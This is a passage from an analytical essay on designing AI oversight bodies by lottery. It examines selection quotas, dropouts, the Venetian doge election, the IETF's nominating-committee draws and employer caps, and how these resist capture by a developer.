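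Organisers can close this gap by producing the list with published software and a seed that nobody could know in advance. MaxEntropy also helps, because it allows only one correct lottery for a given pool and set of quotas. Otherwise, when many lotteries give people the same chances, an organiser or programmer can pick among them.

However, MaxEntropy is harder to represent in a short list. The best available method is to run it once for each panel on the list, which leaves some people on too many panels and others on too few. In the example with 1,000 volunteers, about 40% of the urban graduates would appear on none of 1,000 panels. A list of 10,000 would include nearly all of them and would need only one more ball. Even then, de Azevedo and Gölz guarantee only that everyone's chance is probably within 2.5 percentage points of the right figure, a margin larger than the average chance in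 that pool, which is 2%.

### Dropouts and alternates

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. A panel that fills its quotas at the draw may therefore no longer fill them by the first meeting.

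Organisers often keep alternates in reserve, sometimes paying a whole second panel of them to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas. When the estimates were exactly right, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as choosing replacements from the entire remaining pool. The results were less clear for the actual dropouts in three American assemblies. The full method seemed best in one, but a version that treated everyone as equally likely to leave did best in the other two, one of which had only a single dropout.

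The method picks alternates without randomness, and Assos and colleagues warn that this could make manipulation much worse. A volunteer who knows which groups tend to drop out could claim to belong to one and be sure of becoming an alternate. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) confirm in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* that when a version of this method picks the panel itself, it often selects some people with certainty. They instead draw a panel designed to survive dropouts, and let organisers set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for everyone in the pool. Narrower limits tend to leave the final panel further from its quotas.

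Gambhir and colleagues' approach has another advantage for a body that a company may want to influence, because it allows for people dropping out as a group. They plan for the worst pattern of dropouts consistent with rough estimates of each person's chance of leaving. Assos and colleagues instead assume that people drop out independently of one another. That assumption is reasonable for illness or a lost babysitter, but poor if a developer offers several critics well-paid work in the same week or if one faction walks out together.

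### A quota on attitudes to AI

Organisers of an assembly on AI would probably worry that enthusiasts and opponents would volunteer more readily than people with no firm opinion. They could set a quota on attitudes to AI, and Assos and colleagues say that organisers usually include some measure of political opinion already. But nobody can check what a volunteer really thinks, and organisers have told Baharav and Flanigan that people lie most about characteristics that are hard to verify. So far the liars seem to act alone, though that could change once assemblies have more power.

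Suppose surveys show that 20% of the public are enthusiastic about AI, 30% are worried and 50% are unsure, and a 100-member assembly sets its quotas to match. Its 1,000 volunteers are 400 enthusiasts, 500 worried people and 100 who are unsure. An enthusiast who answers honestly has a 5% chance of a seat. If she says she is unsure, her chance is almost 50%. A campaign could encourage false answers by posting advice online about what to say, and it would not need to know who had been invited.

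If 100 of the 400 enthusiasts took the advice, they would win about 25 of the 50 seats meant for unsure people. Enthusiasts would then hold about 45 seats but be recorded as holding 20. A simple draw with no quota on attitudes would have given them 40. Once 67 enthusiasts lie, about one in six, the quota gives enthusiasts more seats than a simple draw would. Using Goldilocks or MaxEntropy would not change these figures, because with a single quota of this kind, a volunteer's chance of selection is the same under every rule that treats identical forms alike.

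It seems better not to set a quota on attitudes. Organisers can instead ask volunteers about their attitudes and publish how the answers compare with a survey of the public. Volunteers then have much less reason to lie, and readers can see how unrepresentative the pool was. Organisers can make the pool more representative by paying members properly, providing childcare, and following up with people who ignored the first invitation, since many people who are unsure about AI may not care enough to reply.

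If the sponsors insist on a quota, a loose one is safer. Reserving 20 seats for unsure people and 80 for everyone else would give each unsure volunteer a 20% chance of selection and each other volunteer an 8.9% chance. Falsely claiming to be unsure would then roughly double a person's chance rather than multiply it by ten. But if all volunteers answered honestly, the panel would have only 20 unsure members instead of 50.

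Quotas on characteristics that organisers can check against official records, such as age and region, are much less risky, provided somebody does check them. For these quotas, Goldilocks currently has the best evidence of resistance to lying, and the version of MaxEntropy that keeps the selection chances Goldilocks assigns is worth using where it finishes in time. Before fixing the quotas, organisers should add an invented volunteer who gives the scarcest answer to every question and see what chance the algorithm gives her. If she is nearly certain of a seat, they need looser quotas or more volunteers from the scarce groups. They should run the same test on the list of alternates, and choose by lot among sets of alternates that would restore the quotas about equally well.

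## Alternating lots and votes: the election of the Doge of Venice

Venice chose its doge, who served as head of state for life, through five lots and five votes, whereas a citizens' assembly usually fills its seats with one draw. Venice adopted this procedure in 1268 and kept it, with small changes, until the republic fell in 1797. An AI oversight body might use the same method to choose a director or chief inspector, so it matters whether the extra rounds made the doge's office harder to capture.

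### The ten rounds

The voters were the members of the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen that had about 480 members in 1268. Da Mosto (1937), in *Doge*, describes two simpler methods they had used earlier. Around 1172 the council picked eleven electors, who chose the doge. From 1178 it picked four men, who named forty others to choose the doge. Each of the forty needed the approval of three of the four, so a candidate who won over three men could fill the whole electoral body. In 1229 the forty split evenly and had to decide by lot, and Venice then added a forty-first elector.

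The procedure of 1268 kept the forty-one but made the route to them much longer.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed for each name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 men from the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | The 9 choose 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | The 12 choose 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | The 9 choose 45 | 7 of 9 |
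| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | The 11 choose 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The 41 choose the doge | 25 of 41 |

In a voting round, the committee voted for or against each name separately, and a man with enough approvals joined the next committee. If too few names passed, the committee voted again.

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the first election held this way, won by Lorenzo Tiepolo, the son of an earlier doge. Every member of the council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained a scrap of parchment marked "Lector". Officials broke the balls open in front of everyone. From the fourth round on, an eleven-year-old boy drew a ball from a hat for each man. The chronicle agrees with the table, except that it gives eight approvals instead of nine for the committee of twelve.

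The numbers have puzzled scholars, one of whom attributed them to the designers' whims. *Electing the Doge of Venice*, a 2007 paper by the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann, notes that every threshold before the last round is three-quarters of the committee, rounded up, which extends the old rule of three approvals out of four. In committees of these sizes, even four smaller factions acting together could not outvote the largest one. Mowbray and Gollmann also suspect that Venice drew thirty men and then nine, instead of drawing nine directly, because nobody could mix 480 balls properly in one urn.

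No two members of the same family could sit on the same committee, so a large family could not use its numbers to gain several seats. Mowbray and Gollmann treat this ban as part of the whole procedure. Da Mosto dates the ban for the final forty-one electors to 1473, when Venice also excluded the candidates' relatives. If he is right, a large family could have placed several men among the final electors during the procedure's first two centuries. A modern cap on the number of members from one employer serves the same purpose.

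The lots made it hard to know whom to bribe. Before the first draw, each man had less than a 2% chance of being one of the nine who voted in round three, and nobody knew who the final forty-one would be until the ninth round. Uckelman and Uckelman's *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections* describes the same idea elsewhere in medieval Italy. Bologna and Siena, for example, required electors to vote immediately after they were chosen.

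The votes restored some of the advantage that popular candidates could lose in an unlucky draw, because each committee could name men it trusted. The high thresholds gave smaller groups a veto. Three of the nine men in round three could block any name, so the other six had to bargain with them.

However, a faction that controlled an early round could also control the later ones. With seven of the nine seats in round three, it could name forty of its own supporters, and every later lot would then draw from among them. Someone who bribed seven men between the second and third rounds would not need to influence the rest of the procedure. According to the chronicle, the first thirty electors stayed in a room in the palace after they swore their oath, which would have made such a bribe difficult and may have protected the election as much as several of the later rounds did.

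### A model with two factions

To calculate a candidate's chances, Mowbray and Gollmann divide the voters into two factions, each with its own candidate, and assume nobody changes sides during the election. A faction with enough seats to pass names by itself fills the next committee with its own members. If neither faction has enough, Mowbray and Gollmann assume the two split the next committee in proportion to their current seats. They also assume a simple majority of the forty-one decides the final vote, and they leave out the ban on relatives because they have no figures for family sizes.

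Under these assumptions, a faction's chance of winning depends on how many of the nine seats it gets in round three.

| Seats among the nine | Chance of electing the doge |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1955 |
| 4 | 0.3929 |
| 5 | 0.6071 |
| 6 | 0.8045 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 1 |

A faction with three of the nine seats gets 13 or 14 of the next forty. Officials then draw twelve of the forty by lot. About 36% of the time, the larger faction gets at least nine of the twelve, which is enough to approve names alone, and it can't lose from there. The smaller faction gets nine less than once in a thousand draws. Otherwise, neither faction can approve names alone, so they bargain again, and the later draws of nine and eleven men give the smaller faction more chances of a favorable draw.

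Let *q* be the faction's share of a very large electorate and *a*(*i*) its chance of winning with *i* of the nine seats, taken from the table. Its overall chance of winning is

P(win) = Σ *a*(*i*) × C(9, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(9 − *i*)

summed over *i* from 0 to 9. The part after *a*(*i*) is the chance of getting exactly *i* seats. It differs from the calculation for the example board only because the electorate is so large that drawing one person does not affect the odds for the next.

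A faction with 30% of the voters has a 26.7% chance of getting three seats, 17.2% of getting four, 7.4% of getting five, 2.1% of getting six and 0.4% of getting seven or more. Multiplying each figure by the chance of winning with that number of seats gives 5.2%, 6.7%, 4.5%, 1.7% and 0.4%, which add up to 18.5%.

Mowbray and Gollmann compare the Venetian procedure with two simpler ones. In a majority vote, the larger faction always wins. In a random ballot, everyone writes down a name, an official draws one slip, and the person named on it wins.

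| Faction's share of voters | Majority vote | Venetian procedure | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 7.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 33.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 66.6% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 81.5% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 92.7% | 80% |

Solving the same formula for *q* at a given P(win) gives the procedure's resilience, the share of voters an attacker must corrupt to win with that probability. For a 90% chance of winning, an attacker would need about 77% of the voters under the Venetian procedure, 90% under a random ballot, and just over half under a majority vote. For a 10% chance, the attacker would need 23% under the Venetian procedure and 10% under a random ballot, but still half under a majority vote.

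The Venetian procedure therefore protects better than a majority vote against a very strong attacker, but worse against a weak one. Suppose 30% of a large pool of AI specialists would back a developer's candidate for chief inspector. If the whole pool voted and the other 70% united behind one rival, the developer's candidate would always lose. Under the Venetian procedure, he would win nearly one time in five. The procedure would be a bad choice unless the organisers seriously feared that the developer could win over more than half of the pool.

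Mowbray and Gollmann were thinking of computer networks, where one virus can take over most of the machines at once. A company that funds most of the researchers in a small field might have similar influence. But the model covers only voters whom the attacker corrupts before the first lot, so it does not measure how well the procedure resists bribes offered between rounds, which may have worried the Venetians more.

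### What the extra rounds add

It would be natural to expect each added round to make life harder for a faction trying to seize the office. For a minority faction, Mowbray and Gollmann found the opposite. They calculated what would happen if the procedure stopped early and whichever committee then existed chose the doge by majority. For a faction with 30% of a large electorate, their assumptions give these chances:

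| Who chooses the doge | Chance that the 30% faction wins |
|---|---|
| The first 30 | 1.2% |
| The 40 | 9.9% |
| The 25 | 15.3% |
| The 45 | 17.6% |
| The 41 (full procedure) | 18.5% |

A small committee is more likely than a large one to have an unusual balance of factions. When nine men name forty, the new committee is larger but keeps the balance of the nine. The next draw by lot then adds more random variation. Most of this variation comes from the first draw of nine, and each later pair of rounds adds progressively less. Mowbray and Gollmann conclude that a twelve-round procedure would hardly have differed from the ten-round one.

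They also offer a shorter version with seven rounds instead of ten. A lot picks nine people, who choose 45. A second lot picks nine of the 45, who choose another 45. A third lot picks nine of those, who choose the final 45, and this last group elects the leader. Each person chosen for a group of 45 needs the approval of at least seven of the nine. For a faction of any size, the chance of winning differs from the original by less than one in a thousand, so an oversight body could get nearly the same odds as Venice without copying all ten rounds.

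A minority could gain from the procedure without winning. In an electorate of 480, a committee that neither side controlled was more likely than not once the smaller side had 138 supporters, about 29%. In a very large electorate, the chance of such a committee is 53% if the smaller side has 30% of the electorate and 74% if it has 40%. These figures are more reliable than the chances of winning because they don't depend on how the bargaining turns out. They assume only that a faction with three to six of the nine seats can block names but can't pass them alone.

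In Venice, a discontented faction could have stalled an election indefinitely at that point, but none ever did. An AI developer's supporters might not be so restrained, and the developer might benefit from the delay if the post of chief inspector stayed empty. A body using this method would need an acting inspector whom the developer had no reason to prefer.

The procedure also gave candidates a reason to seek wider support. Suppose a winning candidate shared 10,000 ducats equally among his supporters. Under a majority vote of the 480-man council, the best faction to join would have 241 members, who would each get about 42 ducats. More members would only reduce everyone's share. Under the Venetian procedure, a supporter in a faction of 241 could expect about 21 ducats, because the faction would lose almost half the time. His expected share would peak at about 24 ducats in a faction of 357,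 about three-quarters of the council.

Real elections often had more than two candidates. Mowbray and Gollmann simulated such elections by giving each voter a random list of ten favourites and having committees choose people with similar tastes. They ran the election 10,000 times for each of three sets of lists. In each set, one candidate who started with only a small lead won between 2,000 and 2,500 runs. Increasing the number of rounds from six to eight noticeably helped the leading candidates, but further rounds changed little.

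So extra rounds help the weaker side when there are two disciplined factions, but may help the leading candidate when opinion is scattered. The second result is less certain, because it depends on voters knowing one another's preferences well and having no organised factions. It fits what seems to have happened in 1275, though, when the electors chose Jacopo Contarini, who was about eighty, probably as a compromise between the two main factions.

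### High thresholds and bargaining

Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, separates the effect of the lots from that of the thresholds. Her model has only two rounds: a lot picks a committee, which then elects someone by a required number of votes. She assumes that if neither faction has enough votes, they negotiate, and each side's chance of getting its way equals its share of the seats.

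She proves that a minority's chance of winning cannot exceed its share of the electorate, and that raising the threshold brings its chance closer to that limit. Suppose nine people drawn from the example pool of 120 must choose a chief inspector, and the developer's 36 supporters all back one candidate. That candidate wins 9% of the time if five votes are enough, about 14% if six are needed, 22% if seven are needed, and 30% if all nine must agree.

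As found earlier, a high threshold protects the public when a board approves new models, because a board that can't agree on a model can leave it off the market. But a committee that must fill a post has to keep bargaining until someone gets it, so a higher threshold gives the developer's minority more influence.

Molinari also argues that lots weaken the incentive to bribe. If 100 people vote directly and a decision needs 80 votes, 21 opponents can block it but 20 can't, so the twenty-first vote is worth a great deal to a briber. When a lot picks the committee first, each extra supporter raises a faction's chances only slightly, so no single vote is worth as much. This holds only until the draw, after which one of the people drawn may hold the deciding vote.

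*64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) connects the last threshold, 25 of 41, to a theorem by the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff about voting cycles. A cycle occurs when most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so whoever wins, a majority would rather have somebody else. Caplin and Nalebuff showed that requiring about 64% of the vote prevents such cycles if moderate opinions are more common than extreme ones.

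Twenty-five of 41 is 61%, a little below that figure. Their formula gives a lower threshold when voters judge candidates on only a few qualities, so 61% could still be enough. But the theorem applies to large electorates whose opinions cluster around the middle, and 41 noblemen split between two hostile families would meet neither condition. Mowbray and Gollmann mention a simpler possibility, that the threshold was meant to limit Venice's founding families. By tradition there were 24, and if each had one elector, they would need at least one outside vote to reach 25. Mowbray and Gollmann offer this only as a guess, and nobody seems to have found a record of what the designers intended.

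### Five centuries of elections

Venice chose 75 doges by this procedure. Only two came from the same family as their predecessor, and each was his predecessor's brother. Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven came from their predecessor's family, and six of those were the previous doge's sons.

The improvement began about two centuries before Venice adopted the ten-round procedure in 1268, so the procedure cannot explain it. In the middle of the eleventh century, Venice stopped letting doges appoint co-rulers, who had in effect been their chosen successors. From then until 1268, no relative of a doge directly succeeded him. The ten rounds may have helped keep family succession from returning.

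The office also stayed within a narrow group. In 1297 the Great Council closed its list of families, which made it much harder for new ones to join. Of the 75 doges, 70 came from families that had a seat that year, although more than a fifth of those families had died out by 1400. The 75 men shared 44 surnames, and over a third of them came from 13 of the founding families. As with the bags in Florence, the limits on who was eligible determined much of the outcome before any draw began. The procedure helped the great families share the office but did not open it to other Venetians.

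Candidates also found ways to influence individual elections. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, went from 17 approvals among the forty-one electors in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. His opponents alleged that his supporters had voted for a man nobody wanted, to lure others into backing Foscari as the lesser evil, and then suddenly switched to Foscari themselves. He held office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

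The committee seems to have voted on one candidate at a time in 1423, which made such tricks possible. Venice later had the electors vote on all candidates at once. Lines (1986), in *Approval voting and strategy analysis*, calls this the only sincere way to elect a single winner, meaning that voters have no reason to hide their true opinions. An oversight body could do the same without any drawback, whether or not it used lots.

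The person who drew the lots was a weak point. According to Mowbray and Gollmann, a nobleman drew them until 1328, when Venice gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*. Da Mosto also dates the rule to 1328. But the chronicle describes a boy drawing the balls in 1268, so the law may have fixed an existing custom. The youngest member of the doge's inner council prayed in St Mark's on election day, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*.

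Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have cheated by training a boy to favour its members and putting him in the right place at the right time, though they found no evidence that anyone did. They suggest that several noblemen should have chosen the place at the last minute, and that others should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased. Organisers today can address the same weakness more thoroughly with public seeds and combined secret numbers.

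Later elections provide more worrying evidence. Florio, in *«Ai piedi di Sua Serenità»*, describes the election of Nicolò Sagredo in February 1675. People in Venice had treated his victory as certain for some days before the forty-one met, and the forty-one confirmed it in a very short meeting. Vicenza's agent in Venice wrote home that Sagredo's partisans had "procured" the result.

If the lots were meant to keep the outcome unpredictable, they failed. But a predictable result could also mean that nearly everyone had agreed on Sagredo, since a candidate with the support of 90% of the voters would win about 99% of the time in Mowbray and Gollmann's model. The agent's letter suggests organised influence but doesn't show how it worked. The evidence about Paolo Renier, who won 40 of the 41 votes in 1779, is weaker still, because Italy On This Day reports only a popular rumour that he had bought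 the election.

The best evidence of fraud comes from 1676, when the ten rounds failed to prevent misconduct and the Great Council refused to confirm Giovanni Sagredo as doge because of it. From 1538, each of the forty-one electors also needed the approval of a majority of the council. Mowbray and Gollmann's model leaves out this vote, which let the majority reject a minority's electors, so their figures may overstate a minority's chances during the procedure's last 259 years.

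Corruption was a familiar problem in elections to lesser offices. Venetians called the canvassing and trading of votes *broglio*. The first known law against election fraud dates from 1303, and in 1517 the republic created two censors to combat it. Elections to lesser offices also used lots. Molinari describes a system from 1273 in which two draws produced a committee of nine, who needed six votes to choose a magistrate. In the system that became usual, men chosen by lot nominated candidates, and the whole Great Council then voted on the nominees.

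The last step probably helps explain why vote-trading lasted. The council's members knew one another for life and filled posts constantly, so a man could promise his vote today in return for help next year. Choosing the nominators by lot did nothing to stop that. An AI oversight body that drew its nominators by lot but let a small, permanent membership make every appointment would have the same problem.

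### Why Venice was stable

Venice avoided the repeated takeovers that other Italian cities suffered. Coggins and Perali argue that the voting rule contributed to this, while Mowbray and Gollmann, as well as Molinari, think the protection of minorities may have done so. All of them show that the procedure had properties that could have helped, but they cannot show how much it did help, because Venice is a single case and had several other defences.

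The doge had much less power than the length of his election suggests. According to Da Mosto, the doge couldn't open state letters without his councillors present, receive gifts, or leave Venice without permission. From 1501, special inquisitors examined each doge's conduct after his death. He could still propose laws and presided over every council, so the office was worth having, but a faction that won it did not control the state. These limits may have discouraged capture more than the lots did.

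The elections alone evidently did not persuade every powerful man to accept the system. In 1310, 42 years after the procedure began, a group of nobles tried to overthrow the government by force. Venice responded by creating the Council of Ten, a powerful body that policed the nobility. In 1355 Marin Faliero, a doge whom the procedure had selected, plotted against the laws that restricted him. Venice defeated both plots by means other than the elections.

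Molinari also compares Venice with Genoa, a similar trading republic. Genoa's clans were stronger and more hostile to one another, and the city had to call in outside rulers more than once to keep order. High thresholds force rival groups to bargain. Molinari suggests that this bargaining can hold a city together if its factions are willing to cooperate, but could lead to civil war if they are not. On this view, the procedure worked in Venice partly because the nobles already got on well enough to use it.

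Mowbray and Gollmann also think the complexity served as "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for public measures that make people feel safe without making them safer. This would explain the three rounds that their shorter version leaves out. The nobles spent days performing a solemn ritual, showing one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner, and assuring foreign merchants that the city would remain calm. A sixteenth-century engraving of the Palm Sunday procession shows the balotino in a place of honour next to the Grand Chancellor, wearing what looks like a special costume.

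The engraving shows that Venetians honoured the boy who drew the lots, but it can't show that the ceremony made losing factions accept their defeat. Uckelman and Uckelman give a simpler explanation, that the designers made the election complicated to keep out corruption. The two explanations are compatible, since a rule intended to stop bribery could later become a valued tradition.

Using a complex procedure to reassure people is riskier for an AI oversight body. Most people would only read about a ten-round selection afterwards, and might reasonably suspect a hidden trick. For computer systems, Mowbray and Gollmann recommend a simpler procedure and published proofs of its security. That seems better for an oversight body too.

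## Placing the lot before, between or after the other stages

Venice alternated five lots with five votes, but most oversight bodies would need only one lot, and their designers have to decide where to put it. Florence put the lot last, after a commission had voted on every name. It can also come first, so that people drawn at random do the choosing, or between a shortlist and a final choice. The best-documented modern case of putting the lot first is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has drawn lots for more than thirty years and publishes its draws in full.

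### Drawing the people who choose

Companies such as Cisco and Huawei sell equipment that follows the IETF's technical standards, so they have an interest in who leads the organisation. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, sets out the current three-step process for filling the leading posts.

1. A chair draws ten voting members of a nominating committee from a pool of volunteers.
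2. The committee consults widely and names one candidate for each open post. About half the seats on the two main leadership bodies, the steering group and the architecture board, come up each year.
3. Another body confirms or rejects each candidate. After a rejection, the committee has to name somebody else.

This order does little to reduce the leaders' ability, because the lot picks only the committee members, who are free to look for the best leaders. It also leaves the leaders without a lasting patron. A committee dissolves after about 15 months, while a leader normally serves for two years, so a leader who wants another term will have to satisfy ten people who have not been drawn yet.

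Under *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023), volunteers qualify if they have attended three of the last five IETF meetings in person or online, have chaired or been secretary of a working group in the past three years, or have written or edited at least two IETF documents in the past five years. Sitting leaders may not volunteer.

For the IETF's first few nominating committees, a member of the clergy drew names from a container, and one year the chair's spouse did. Since 1997 the IETF has used a formula. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the current version, a variant of the public draw with lottery numbers and a hash function. The chair hashes the lottery results together with a counter, divides the hash by the number of people on the list, and adds one to the remainder to get the position of the first member. The chair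 then removes that person from the list and repeats the calculation with the next counter.

In July 2026 the pool had 168 people, and the seed came from lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The first remainder was 20, so the 21st person on the list got the first seat.

Eastlake also gives lessons from draws that went wrong. The list must never change after publication, because adding or removing one name changes the divisor and could change every later result. A name whose eligibility is in doubt stays on the list, and the chair skips it if it comes up. Share prices make poor seeds because trading halts and mergers have caused disputes over which figure to use. The last source to report should supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over it could work out which value would suit him.

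### A cap on members from one employer

No more than two committee members may have the same main employer. The chair goes down the list in the order drawn and passes over anyone whose employer already has two seats. In *Re: NomCom 2012-2013*, a message to the IETF's mailing list, Eastlake (2012) explained that the organisation adopted the cap because some early committees had appeared biased. He was replying to a participant who had found that 44 of that year's 98 volunteers came from Huawei, Cisco and Ericsson.

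Suppose an AI safety body copied this arrangement and drew a committee of ten from a pool of 120 people, 48 of whom (40%) worked for one developer. Without a cap, the developer's employees would hold four seats on average and a majority of six or more in 15.6% of draws. If the committee needed seven votes to name anyone, four employees could block any candidate, and they would hold at least four seats in 62% of draws. With a cap of two, they would hold exactly two seats in 96% of draws and fewer in the rest.

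Under the cap, each of the developer's 48 employees would have a 4.1% chance of a seat, compared with 11.2% for each of the other 72 if they all had different employers. That is hard on an honest engineer who happens to work for a large company, and it wastes talent if the company employs many of the best people in the field.

The cap's effect also depends on what counts as one employer. If the developer's 48 supporters worked for three nominally separate companies, 16 at each, they could again win six seats, and would do so 5.3% of the time. If they worked for 24 small firms with two people each, the cap would never apply and their chance of a majority would return to 15.6%.

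The IETF met a mild version of this problem in 2022. The written rule refers only to a volunteer's "primary affiliation". That year's chair, Salz, announced in *One week left to object* (2022) that a volunteer from Futurewei, a research subsidiary of Huawei, could not serve because two people from Huawei already had seats. That decision seems right, but a less careful chair could have read the rule differently. An AI body would have to settle harder cases, such as a developer's main investor, its cloud provider, or a research institute that depends on its grants. It should settle them in writing before the draw, when nobody knows whom the decision will help.

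The rules leave another gap after the draw. A member who changes jobs during the term keeps the seat, even if the new employer then has three members. This protects people who make an ordinary career move, and most such moves are surely innocent, but a company could exceed the cap by hiring sitting members. An AI body could let a member whose move breaches the cap stay in the discussions but not vote.

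### Whether companies have flooded the pool

Duke calculates that with 300 legitimate volunteers and no cap, an attacker would need 365 volunteers of its own, 55% of the enlarged pool, for an even chance of winning six of the ten seats. With the cap, at least three companies would have to work together to win a majority.

Duke puts the number for three such companies at 771 volunteers, which looks too high. If the chair goes down the list and skips surplus names, as the rules require, three companies would have an even chance with about 190 volunteers each, or about 570 in all. The cap still makes an attack considerably harder, and the attackers would have to trust one another to keep it secret.

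Creating an eligible volunteer used to take three trips to meetings around the world. Since the IETF began to count online attendance, it can take as few as three logins over about eight months, at no cost. Duke relies on somebody noticing such an attempt, arguing that hundreds of strangers logging in and out would attract attention and that the leadership would have months to investigate before the draw.

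In 2022 the pool jumped from 116 people to a record 266, which is a warning sign by Duke's standard. *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment* (Salz, 2023) found the reason unclear. The newer routes to eligibility don't explain the jump, since only eight of the 266 depended on having chaired a group or written documents.

The mix of employers among the volunteers suggests a more innocent explanation. An interim list of 284 names, which Nottingham (2022) forwarded to colleagues, includes about 35 people from Huawei and 12 from Futurewei, together 17% of the total. Huawei's share was 16% in 2012, and the two companies together had 17% again in the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025). If a company had flooded the pool in 2022, its share should have been much larger that year. People could also volunteer in 2022 by ticking a box when they registered for a meeting,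 which may account for part of the increase.

The lists do show steady, open sponsorship by large employers. In the IETF's *Final List of volunteers for the 2019-2020 NomCom*, the 2019 chair thanked several companies for their support. Volunteers whom a company pays without employing them can't be identified from the lists, so the lists are weaker evidence against a subtle attack than against a crude one.

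Without a cap, a company with 17% of the pool would almost never win a majority of ten seats, but it would get three or more in nearly a quarter of draws. In the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), four of the first ten names drawn came from Huawei. The cap reduced them to two, the chair passed over another Huawei name before filling the last seats, and nobody challenged the result.

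An easier defence is to get more people to volunteer. According to Salz, 1,438 people could have volunteered in 2022, and fewer than one in five did. Against 1,438 legitimate volunteers, an attacker not limited by a cap would need about 1,750 people for an even chance of a majority, instead of 365. This is a reason for AI oversight bodies to enrol everyone eligible unless they opt out.

### The stages after the IETF's draw

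Neither the lot nor the cap limits who can stand for the posts. CENTR's *Diversity at any price?* reported that two of the candidates for a new IETF chair worked for Futurewei. CENTR, an association of internet domain registries, took this as a sign that Huawei wanted to sponsor its first IETF chair. Huawei may have wanted this, but experienced engineers usually work for some company, and their candidacies alone don't show a company plan. A randomly drawn committee is useful here because it can judge such candidates on their records without owing their employer anything.

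The committee's chair is a more obvious opening for influence. The president of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, appoints the chair, who runs the draw and sets the committee's voting rules. The chair has no vote on candidates, and anyone can check the draw. But a chair who required seven votes instead of six would make it easier for a minority to block a candidate.

The last stage is confirmation. The architecture board reviews candidates for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees review candidates for the architecture board. Duke counts on these bodies to stop a captured committee. They could also block an honest committee's choices, because the rules Kucherawy and colleagues describe set no limit on the number of rejections, and the discussions are confidential, so a candidate may never learn that a confirming body rejected her.

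If an honest committee picks a chief inspector from the example pool of 120 without regard to anyone's sympathies, there is a 30% chance that the job goes to one of the developer's 36 supporters. If a confirming body friendly to the developer can reject one candidate, the chance rises to 51%. With two rejections it is 66%, and with unlimited rejections the confirming body can keep rejecting candidates until it gets one it likes.

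An AI body could allow one rejection per post and require published reasons for it. It could also borrow an IETF rule for mid-term vacancies, which treats a candidate as approved if the confirming body doesn't respond within two weeks. That would stop a developer's friends from keeping the inspector's post empty by never deciding.

### The same official before and after the lot

For the nine-seat example board, the order of the stages matters much less for safety than how many names an official can discard.

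Suppose an official may reject a quarter of the names. If he acts before the lot, he cuts the pool from 120 to 90, and the lot draws nine. If he acts after it, the lot draws 12 people and he keeps nine. An official working for the developer would reject neutral people and keep the developer's supporters. An honest official would try to keep the 20 most able candidates.

| Share of names the official may reject | Developer's majority if he is captured and acts before the lot | Developer's majority if he is captured and acts after the lot | Average number of the 20 most able on the board if he is honest |
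|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 26% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Half | 75% | 68% | 3.0 |
| Two-thirds | 100% | 96% | 4.5 |

A captured official can do similar damage before or after the lot. Before it, he controls who can be drawn. If he is allowed to cut the pool to 40 names, he can keep all 36 of the developer's supporters and only four neutral people, so every possible draw gives the developer a majority. After the lot, he can undo a fair draw by selecting supporters from among those drawn. He needs only five for a majority, and a draw of 27 people includes at least that many 96% of the time.

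As the last column shows, an honest official who may reject two-thirds of the names triples the number of highly able members, which is why designers give officials this freedom. Whether to allow it depends on how likely the official is to be honest. The table suggests caution, because the developer's chance of a majority rises steeply as the share of names the official may reject goes from a quarter to a half.

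Putting the lot in the middle divides this freedom to reject names between two officials. One cuts the pool from 120 to 90, the lot draws 12, and the other keeps nine. If both are honest, the board has 2.7 of the 20 most able people on average, nearly as many as when a single official may reject half. If the developer captures only one official and the other ignores candidates' sympathies, the developer's chance of a majority is 26% or 27%. If it captures both, its chance rises to 57%, still less than with one captured official who can reject half the names.

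This advantage disappears if the two officials answer to the same person. A minister who appoints both the shortlisting committee and the final selectors controls both stages, and the draw between them mainly makes the result look fairer than it is. The same is true if one developer funds the universities that nominate candidates and also has friends on the body that makes the final choice.

The order of the stages affects how long a developer has to apply pressure. When the lot comes last, members can start work the same day, which leaves little time for bribes. When the lot comes first, the developer knows who the selectors are for months before they decide. It can offer them jobs, flatter them, or send them damaging stories about a candidate it fears. The IETF's rules condemn lobbying and campaigning by candidates, but private conversations between colleagues are hard to police.

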